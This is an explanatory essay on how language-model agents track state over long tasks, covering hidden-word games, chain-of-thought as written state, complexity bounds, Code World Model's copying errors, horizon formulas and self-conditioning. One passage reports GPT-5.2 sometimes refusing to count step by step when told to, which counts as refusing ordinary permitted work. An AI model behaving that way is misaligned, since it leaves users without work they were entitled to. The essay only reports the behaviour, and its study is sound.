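Here H_{t−1} is the conversation so far, x_t is the user's new message, and π gives the probability of each reply y_t. Suppose the agent is hosting Hangman and has shown six blanks. "Galaxy" and "jungle" both fit. If the user asks whether the word contains an A, the right answer is yes for "galaxy" and no for "jungle". But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it answers with the same probabilities and cannot be reliably right in both. The agent can keep the word fixed only by revealing enough in the conversation to identify it.

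This proof doesn't depend on TC0 or the number of layers. A network of unlimited depth would fail too, because the information is missing from its input. The proof doesn't rule out an agent that looks consistent from the outside, which could choose each answer so that some word still fits and settle on a word at the end.

To catch this, Baldelli and colleagues copied each conversation after four turns and continued the copies separately. In one copy they asked for the secret. In the others they asked about five candidates, one per copy, all of which fitted the conversation so far and one of which was the secret revealed in the first copy. The agent passed if it confirmed that candidate and no other. They tested four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters on Hangman and on a training exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asks about symptoms.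 Each combination of model, task and set-up had 50 runs. The table gives the range across the four models:

| What the model can see besides the conversation | Hangman, passed (%) | Hidden illness, passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| Notes from one of four existing memory systems | 0–14 | 0–50 |
| All of its earlier reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100 | 18–96 |

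The existing memory systems mostly failed because they stored the wrong things. One recorded which letters the user wanted to guess and how many lives the game allowed, but not the secret word. The private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. The low scores of 16 and 18 percent in the illness task both come from a 32-billion-parameter model that tended to reveal the illness in the conversation even though it had a private place to store it.

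Baldelli and colleagues also tested commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3 chose "galaxy" in its reasoning, but on the next turn it reasoned from "jungle" and told the user that the word had no A. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) makes a similar case about chat and voice assistants that host Bulls and Cows, a game of guessing a hidden number.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler test. A model is told to think of a number from 1 to n and is then asked, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model has fixed a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" must add to one. With ten numbers, "no" is right nine times out of ten, so a model that always gives the most likely answer would say "no" every time, and the sum would be zero. A sum of one would still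 not prove that the model had fixed a number, because a model that said "yes" at random a tenth of the time would produce the same total.

According to AWS's documentation page *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude models up to version 4.5, Anthropic's API automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes newer behaviour, in which Claude can build on its earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back. A number chosen in the reasoning could then survive to the next turn.

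The same problem can affect an agent that keeps no secrets. In its reasoning, the agent may decide that a failing test is unreliable and choose to ignore its result until a later fix. If the harness drops that reasoning and nothing else records the decision, the model cannot recover it on the next call, however few steps have passed.

### How often the hard case occurs

Agents track state constantly, but the theorem limits them only when three conditions hold. The facts they need must change by reordering or something harder, many such changes must have accumulated since the last observation or record, and the agent must work out the result in a fixed number of passes. An agent that keeps a budget or edits a configuration file never meets the first condition, however long the task runs.

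Real updates can also be hard to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* examined CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions with given inputs and known outputs. It measured each function's sensitivity, the number of steps at which a change to a variable's value could affect the final output. Sensitivity is low when code overwrites variables, since a later value wipes out earlier ones, and high when code increments or swaps them, since nearly every step matters. The functions fell into two main clusters, one with very low and one with very high sensitivity, so a good deal of ordinary code involves more than looking up the latest value.

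However, highly sensitive code is not necessarily NC1-hard. A running total is as sensitive as a problem can be, because every amount affects the result, but a TC0 circuit can compute it. So we can't tell from the CruxEval result how many of the sensitive functions contain long chains of swaps and how many only add things up.

Results on StateBench suggest that whether a task is easy in theory is a poor guide to whether current models can do it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well when programs only set or overwrote variables. They fell to chance on both increments and swaps at some program length between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The proven limit cannot explain the failures on increments, because increments are in TC0. It may not explain the failures on swaps either, because these are reasoning models and the limit does not apply to a model that writes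 out its steps.

StateBench presents the same updates in six formats, and smaller models did far better when a sequence resembled a familiar long-context test than when it described changes to spreadsheet cells. The difference must therefore come from what the models had learned rather than from the depth of the network.

The theorem is most likely to matter when an agent reads code without running it, such as when it reviews a proposed change. Variables in the code take their values from one another, and the text usually contains none of the intermediate results.

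## Writing intermediate states down as chain-of-thought

A model that reads code without running it can avoid tracking many updates internally by writing down the state as it goes, because the written text re-enters the network at the bottom layer. If a model with 60 layers needs 40 of them to work out that `b` holds 1, only the top 20 can build on that result in the same pass. Once the model has written "b = 1", all 60 layers can use that result to compute the next update.

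Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing down an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero. The number of steps the network can perform in sequence then grows with the length of the text, though the network itself gets no deeper. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe an "effective depth" proportional to the length of the written solution.

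This works only if the text contains intermediate results. In a 2022 experiment, Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots, about as long as its normal reasoning, before answering. The model did no better than when it answered immediately, which Li and colleagues explain with their theory. A newer model may do some extra parallel work at the dots, as GPT-6 Astra did with its filler numbers, but a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

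*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying state from one forward pass to the next, since the model otherwise retains nothing between passes. It warns against reading the tokens as a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer. They can still support state tracking as long as later passes can use them.

### The five variables again

With a written state after every line, the program with five variables becomes a series of lookups:

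| Line | State the model writes | Where the two new values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a=1 b=2 c=3 d=4 e=5 | The program |
| `a, b = b, a` | a=2 b=1 c=3 d=4 e=5 | `b` and `a` in the starting state |
| `b, c = c, b` | a=2 b=3 c=1 d=4 e=5 | `c` and `b` in the state after line 1 |
| `c, e = e, c` | a=2 b=3 c=5 d=4 e=1 | `e` and `c` in the state after line 2 |

To write the final value of `e`, the model has to find the third line, read that `e` takes the old value of `c`, and copy that value from the latest written state. It needs the same three lookups whether the program has 3 lines or 3,000. The tracking load d never rises above 1 because the model never has to combine two lines.

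A model that already knows the question can write much less. If it only needs `e`, it can trace back from `e` to `c`, then `b`, then `a`, which started at 1. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a similar task, following a chain of pointers through a list, one written token per link is enough, however long the list is. An agent in the middle of a task usually doesn't know which facts it will need later, so it can't always take this shortcut.

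### What a given number of steps adds

The benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out most of the rates, and Li and colleagues sharpened the one for logarithmic growth:

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
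|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | Any tracking problem with a fixed, finite set of states, including the five-object problem |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | No single figure | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

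Ten written steps add little because the model can write so few different texts in them. If each token were a choice between two symbols, ten tokens could form only 1,024 texts. A circuit can contain a copy of the computation for each text, check in parallel which text the model would have written, and output the corresponding answer. This widens the circuit but adds only constant depth. Real vocabularies are larger, but with logarithmically many steps the number of possible texts still grows only polynomially with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a looser bound for this case and could not find a concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

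Ten rounds of pairwise merging inside the network do far more than ten written tokens, because the first round alone can merge 500 pairs of updates, while each token records just one choice from the vocabulary. So a model that tracks state in text has to write a number of tokens roughly proportional to the number of updates.

With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can also run arbitrary programs, the hardest case in the earlier table of agent tasks. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a moving head reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token per step of the machine, recording only what the machine did at that step. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* how the model finds the symbol now under the head. It adds up all the head's movements to get its position,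 finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. A transformer can easily do both the addition and the search in a single pass. A model can therefore track a very large state by writing down only the changes, provided it can find the right entry later.

Merrill and Sabharwal's general result bounds the power of written reasoning from both sides. If logarithmic factors are left out, it reads

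TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that a transformer can solve with about t written steps. A transformer that writes t steps can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t steps, but none that would take the machine more than roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

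*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) uses these two bounds to show that even a slight increase in any budget of at least n steps, for example from n to n^1.01, makes some new problems solvable. The two bounds alone prove this only for an increase from t to t⁹. The paper extends the result to smaller increases by padding the input with meaningless symbols, an old trick in complexity theory. Unlike the limit on five-object tracking, this result needs no unproved assumption. A cap on reasoning tokens that grows only in proportion to the input therefore permanently rules out some problems, though the theorem does not establish whether any of them come up in an agent's work.

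### Small networks that learn to write

Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer that writes out its steps in ordinary mathematical notation can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length with five layers and solve systems of linear equations with four, both modulo a fixed prime. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can solve either task directly. The researchers also trained transformers on these two tasks and on two standard programming problems. Those that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions could produce whole solutions, even for inputs longer than any in training.

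Li and colleagues tested whether writing out steps helps simply because worked solutions give a network more to learn from. They trained small transformers on five-object tracking in three ways. Some were trained only on the final answers. Others also had to predict the correct running result at each position of the input, but could not write it down and read it back. The rest were trained to write the same running results as text before the answer. Only the networks that wrote solved the task well. Accuracy for the others was mostly about 20 percent, no better than picking one of the five objects at random. The second group had the same information in training as the third, so the difference came from being able to use each result as input. Networks trained by He and colleagues did much better without writing, so these low scores partly reflect how well the training worked.

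### Chat models with and without written steps

Networks trained for one puzzle learn exactly what to write. Rezaee and colleagues tested whether general chat models do this when told to explain their reasoning. Besides the swaps on a line and the light switches described earlier, they used a task in which people swap the objects in their hands. The table gives accuracy after ten updates, in percent, first without and then with an instruction to reason in writing:

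| Model | Places (chance 50) | Objects (chance 33) | Lights (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53 → 47 | 38 → 36 | 45 → 53 |
| Mixtral | 40 → 41 | 42 → 38 | 41 → 78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 44 → 52 | 36 → 34 | 66 → 52 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 52 → 84 | 24 → 62 | 68 → 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98 |

With 50 sequences per test, a difference of 10 or 15 points could easily be due to chance. The larger Llama model gained much more than that. The smaller Llama and GPT-3.5 showed no reliable gain by the tenth update, although GPT-3.5 rose from 54 to 85 percent on the places task when there was just one swap.

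GPT-4o probably wrote out intermediate steps even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Its replies got longer as the number of updates grew, with a correlation of 0.85 without the instruction to reason and 0.91 with it. Its high scores are therefore weak evidence of what it can track in one forward pass. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was close to zero even with the instruction, so its replies did not tend to get longer when there was more to track.

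The prompts may have contributed to this. In the two swapping tasks, the worked example went straight to the final positions ("Considering all the previous movements, Person B is at position 2") without writing down any intermediate states. The example for the lights task went through the switches one by one. Mixtral gained 37 points on the lights and nothing on the swaps, which would fit a model that copied the example's format. But the lights task is also easier, since it needs only a lookup, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. All five models are now old. Any agent that relies on written state still has to record the right information, and telling it to think step by step doesn't ensure that it will.

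### A model that writes every variable after every line

Code World Model (CWM), which Meta's research lab FAIR released in 2025, learned a fixed format for writing down intermediate states. Its training data included records of Python programs running, with a snapshot of all the variables for each executed line. Given a program, CWM predicts such a record, alternating between the next line to run and the resulting values. Two dots stand for a value that did not change.

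*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested how long CWM could track state this way. Each program gave five variables starting values, then reassigned all five at once on each of the next 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 lines, for example `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. This is five-object tracking written as code. A run counted as correct only if all five final values were right.

Accuracy fell as the programs got longer and then collapsed. The paper reports the collapse beyond 64 lines, while an accompanying blog post, also called *Debugging Code World Models*, reports zero accuracy at 64 lines and above. CWM writes the whole state after every line, so the limit on how well a transformer can track state in a single pass should not apply to it, even though one would expect such a curve from a transformer that reaches that limit.

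The records showed what went wrong. In a shorter example with three variables, the program sets `a`, `b` and `c` to 6, 6 and 8 and then has two lines:

- `a, b, c = b, c, a`
- `a, b, c = b, a, c`

CWM copied the first line correctly and wrote the correct result, 6, 8, 6. For the second line, it wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which is not in the program, and gave the values 6, 6, 8. The right answer was 8, 6, 6. The values CWM gave are correct for the line it wrote, so its error was in copying the program.

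To test whether this explained the collapse, Rahmani used teacher forcing, supplying the correct line at every step so that CWM had to predict only the values. Accuracy at 128 lines rose to 90 percent, so most of the failures on long programs came from copying the next line. Rescoring the original runs would not have revealed this. GPT-5's accuracy on the same programs also fell quickly, but the prompt told it to reply with only the final values, so the result is weak evidence of how well it tracks state when it writes out intermediate states.

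The strength of the 90 percent figure depends on what Rahmani supplied. According to the paper, Rahmani corrected only the line, so CWM had to build on its own earlier values for 128 updates. Getting through all of them nine times out of ten implies about one error in 1,200 updates. But according to one sentence in the blog post, Rahmani also supplied the correct state after each line. If so, each prediction started from a correct state, and the figure would describe a single update. A model that gets one update in ten wrong would almost never get through 128 unaided. The worked example in both versions marks only the line as forced, which favours the first, stronger reading.

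The experiment does not explain why copying fails. To find the next line, the model has to know where it is in the program, which is a small state-tracking problem of its own. It could look for the line it has just executed and take the one below, but this stops working when lines repeat. There are only 120 ways to reorder five variables, so a program with 128 such lines must contain repeats. If the lines are drawn at random, about two thirds of them also appear elsewhere in the program, compared with about 6 percent in a program of eight lines. Including a line number in each written step might help, because the model could then look up the next number instead of matching text.

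An agent that acts in a real environment has an advantage here, since its transcript records each command it ran. The copying error is more of a danger when an agent works through code, a plan or a long list of changes by reasoning alone and has to track which step it has reached.

### Long traces and strings

Rahmani also gave CWM ordinary short programs from two benchmarks and asked for their output. It was right on 85.0 percent of 800 programs from CruxEval and 91.4 percent of 723 from HumanEval. Some of the failures occurred because the record exceeded the space allowed, which was 8,000 tokens according to the paper and 32,000 according to the blog post. Loops lengthen the record because each iteration adds a snapshot, and a loop within a loop over n items can add n² of them. On HumanEval, CWM ran out of space on 4.1 percent of the programs and gave a wrong answer on 4.5 percent.

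Most of the wrong answers involved strings, meaning pieces of text. On CruxEval, strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs but 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rahmani then took 15 simple string functions that CWM handled with an average accuracy of 95.3 percent on their own, and nested them, so that the output of one became the input of the next:

| Functions nested | CWM's accuracy (%) | Expected from 95.3% per function (%) |
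|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 91 |
| 3 | 58 | 87 |
| 4 | 39 | 82 |
| 5 | 25 | 79 |

So errors grew much faster than they would if each function failed independently. CWM made no mistakes with seven other kinds of data, such as lists, sets and true-or-false values, even when five functions were nested.

Rahmani blames the way that models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in the text "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model that searches for the separator's token doesn't find it and splits the text in the wrong place. Each string operation can also change how the rest of the text is divided. This explanation is plausible, but some of the gap between strings and other data types may exist because the string functions are harder. Many of them loop over every character, while functions for the other types include `x and True` and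 one that returns its input unchanged. There were also only ten test cases for each of the other types, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Splitting complicated lines into simple ones helped a little. CWM writes the state only after a whole line, so when a line contains several operations, it has to work out the intermediate values without writing them down. When Rahmani rewrote the failed programs to give each intermediate value its own variable, accuracy on CruxEval rose from 85.0 to 90.4 percent, though the score could not have gone down because only failed programs were rewritten. With five nested string functions, accuracy rose only from 25 to 28 percent, so unwritten intermediate values were not the main problem there. Rewriting can also cause failures, because the extra steps make the record longer and more likely to run out of space.

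### What written state costs

If writing five variables takes 20 tokens, writing them after each of a thousand updates takes 20,000. If an agent's state consists of 300 facts of 10 tokens each, writing all of it a thousand times would take 3 million tokens. Writing only the changed fact after each update would take 10,000, but the agent may then have to look far back in the text to find a fact's current value. As with rereading a file, the agent can compromise by writing the full state only at intervals and combining the few updates in between without writing down the intermediate states.

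Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes roughly a hundred times as much attention computation. And the model has to produce the tokens one after another, so it loses some of the speed that made the transformer attractive.

Better prompting cannot always bring the number down. Tomlinson and colleagues model a transformer as a system that can move only a limited amount of information from one part of its input to another while it produces a token. Under this assumption, they prove that three problems need a number of written tokens at least proportional to the size of the input:

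- deciding whether a row of bits contains more ones than zeros
- finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last one, give a multiple of a set number
- deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network

The first of these is in TC0, because a single majority gate solves it. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, likewise note evidence that transformers need written steps for many problems in TC0, such as parity and multiplication. The two papers differ on parity, which needs a linear number of steps under the simplified form of attention that Amiri and colleagues study but is easy in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. The exact number of steps therefore depends on how the transformer is simplified, but a problem's membership in TC0 does not mean that a model can solve it without written steps.

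Tomlinson and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 on their three problems, with inputs of up to about 100 items and 500 cases for each size. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. When the model had to reason in its visible reply within 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the second and third problems. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect on both and used far fewer tokens than it did without a limit. Written reasoning can therefore be shortened, but a fixed limit on its length will fail once the input is large enough.

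### What the theory guarantees

Like the proof about pairwise merging, the theorems about written steps show only that suitable weights exist. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, these weights make each attention head focus perfectly on the right positions. The proof also uses numerical precision that increases with the length of the text and a slightly modified way of normalising activations. Such a network would have a step accuracy of exactly 1, but the theorems don't show how close to 1 a trained model will get. They also don't cover what happens after a mistake, when the wrong state sits in the context as input for every later step.

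A model may not carry out even a very simple procedure that it is capable of. GPT-5.2 counted ones correctly with its internal reasoning switched on. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched the reasoning off and told the model to count step by step in its reply, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the steps.

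## How tracking errors grow over a long task

An agent that writes down its state after every update still has to get each update right. Suppose it does so with probability p, that p stays the same whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H updates without an error is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

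p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the step accuracy and H is the horizon length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,930 | about 100 |

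When p is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 improves the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, which looks like a plateau, but it adds more than 600 steps to the horizon.

The last column is less encouraging. An agent that must complete 5,000 dependent updates with 99 percent reliability can make only about one error per 500,000 updates. With the correct lines supplied, Code World Model got 90 percent over 128 updates on the better reading of its result, and even that implies a 50 percent horizon of only about 840 updates.

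Errors sometimes behave as the formula assumes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied a type of carrying mistake in long addition that it calls a close carry error. If a model makes this mistake with the same probability p at each of n carries where it could occur, independently of the others, it gets the sum right with probability (1 − p)^n. On problems with exactly 15 of these carries, some models' mistakes fitted this pattern.

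### A half-life in human working time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps, using METR's data on software and research tasks. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means what a human would get done in that time. Its success rate on a task that takes a human time t is

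S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent one, and a 99 percent horizon about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. That is a ratio of a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

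Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

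A lower k predicts higher success rates on very long tasks but shorter horizons at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/70 when k is 1. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the 99 percent horizon falls from about nine minutes to about half a minute. However, the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer. Ord therefore calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

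It is also unclear whether the failure rate really falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1 percent risk of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 5 percent risk. Among 60-minute tasks, the agent completes 94 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones, or 49 percent overall. Among 120-minute tasks, it completes 89 percent of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 44 percent overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 49 percent success at 60 minutes would imply about 24 percent at 120 minutes. The agent's 44 percent is higher, so the failure rate seems to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task.

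Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) went further in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that many curves of the kind METR fits could come from tasks in which the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as the work goes on, and that no amount of data with one run per task can distinguish these cases. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the risk falls within a task, but this result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Testing this assumption requires experiments that score individual steps.

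### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests almost nothing but tracking. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In every turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs and the user provides the plan, so any mistake is one of execution.

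The main test used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Roughly a tenth of the answers counted as wrong because they broke the required format, so some failures were not tracking errors.

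Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no more knowledge at turn 50 than at turn 1. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when each skill was tested separately. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, their accuracy still fell slowly over time. Keeping the total therefore caused errors on its own, and combining it with the lookup caused more.

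### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. So the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

Accuracy may fall over a long task because the context gets longer, or because a model that sees its own mistakes makes more of them, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

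Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer, but their size did not reduce the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history full of wrong sums makes them more likely to produce further wrong sums.

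Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards correct results). Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. If they added up all the words again at every turn, they weren't carrying a total forward, and their work grew with each turn.

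Other remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models told to think step by step still made more errors when the reasoning in their history contained mistakes. Telling models to first check their previous total helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and Qwen3 sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers added little. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent that has to remember a deadline from step 3 can't safely delete its early turns.

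Deleting mistakes from the history can also do harm when an agent acts on a real environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers had demonstrated self-conditioning with invented histories that weren't connected to any environment. If an agent has written a wrong value to a file, removing that step from its context leaves the wrong value in place, and the agent may lose its only clue that the file needs fixing.

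Later work suggests that reasoning may not always keep errors in the context from causing new ones. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems in their context, and accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent. The new answers tended to contain errors structured like the old ones. Some of the drop remained even when a model had outside feedback or correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. A failed proof or plan contains more to imitate than a wrong total does, which could explain why it is harder to ignore.

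*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that length and earlier errors had separate effects in long written answers.

The evidence from real agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed. An agent stuck in a loop of useless searches would fit that description whether its earlier errors had made it less accurate or it simply had no other approach to try.

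### The same steps inside a longer task

Self-conditioning can't explain why a model does worse on the first steps of a long task, before it has made any mistakes. Zhao tested for this effect with a chain of small calculations, each multiplying the previous result by one number and adding another. The model received all the multipliers and addends at the start. Zhao paired each 24-step task with a 48-step task whose first half was identical. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted both tasks in each of 100 pairs eight times.

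The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three repetitions with new problems gave similar results. In one of them, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right less often when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at step 48, a difference of 31.5 percentage points.

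Much of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens in the Qwen3-8B experiment that isolated this factor. The models may have had more trouble finding the right entry, or their longer reasoning may have given them more chances to make a mistake. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long task into short ones can therefore help, as long as the agent starts each part from a correct state.

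So a step accuracy measured on short tasks can be too high for long ones, even before self-conditioning begins, which would make the horizon formula too optimistic. But the formula also assumes that agents never repair an error, which makes it too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. If checks catch and fix a share c of errors before they cause harm, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − c). With a step accuracy p of 0.999 and checks that catch nine errors out of ten, the 50 percent horizon rises from 693 steps to about 6,900.

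### How one wrong value spreads

Without repair, a single error can last for the rest of the task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time without hidden reasoning. For each record, the model had to write a count of the records so far, along with a code and a sum, and flag any record it had seen before. It made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. In a separate test, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's own history. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

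Counting up by one is about the easiest tracking task, and a model can do it by continuing a pattern. But when a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the model made at least one counting error in all 20 runs, even though it processed individual records about as well as before. A list of the codes it had already seen, which was meant to help, disrupted the count just as reliably. An agent's context is full of similar material, such as long tool outputs and repeated instructions.

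An error spreads further when more of the later work builds on the wrong value. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined a task in which later sums use the results of earlier ones. In one 64-step run, the agent made 19 errors because it lacked a value it needed. Another 26 steps were wrong only because they used an earlier wrong result. The agent made no other calculation errors, so counting every wrong answer as a separate mistake would have more than doubled the error count.

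Errors can also cluster in particular parts of a task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one model carried out MD5, a standard algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, through a chain of 196 tool calls. A second model did the arithmetic, while the first kept track of four values that change places in every round. Most runs that failed did so because the first model mixed up the order of the values, or dropped or repeated a step. Arithmetic errors were rare, and voting among several answers could remove them.

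One tracking error, a jump from 40 to 48, always occurred at the same point. This violates the formula's assumption that mistakes are random and equally likely at every step. Rerunning the agent may not help much, because it can fail at the same place.

### Six steps without writing, 2,176 with it

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could handle in a single turn by raising the number until accuracy dropped below 80 percent. Without written reasoning, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

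The theorem about single passes doesn't explain this result. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in principle look up all the numbers in parallel and add them at once, because adding a list of numbers is in TC0. A model that fails at seven numbers hasn't learned to do the sum in one pass, but a better-trained model might.

That caveat applies only to the test with many words in one turn. In the main experiment the words arrive one at a time, so the model can't add them all in parallel. But the theorem doesn't explain the failures there either, because the model writes its total after every turn. Each pass needs just one lookup and one addition, and the tracking load d never rises above 1.

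To make the single-turn test harder to solve in parallel, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices, which the model had to multiply in order. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. The researchers believe that long chains of such products lie outside TC0, but multiplying two matrices is a small, fixed calculation, so the theorem can't explain this failure.

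Nobody seems to have published results on this test for the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on chains of up to ten lookups, so the limit of six is probably out of date. But newer models still get worse on longer tasks of other kinds, as they did on StateBench.

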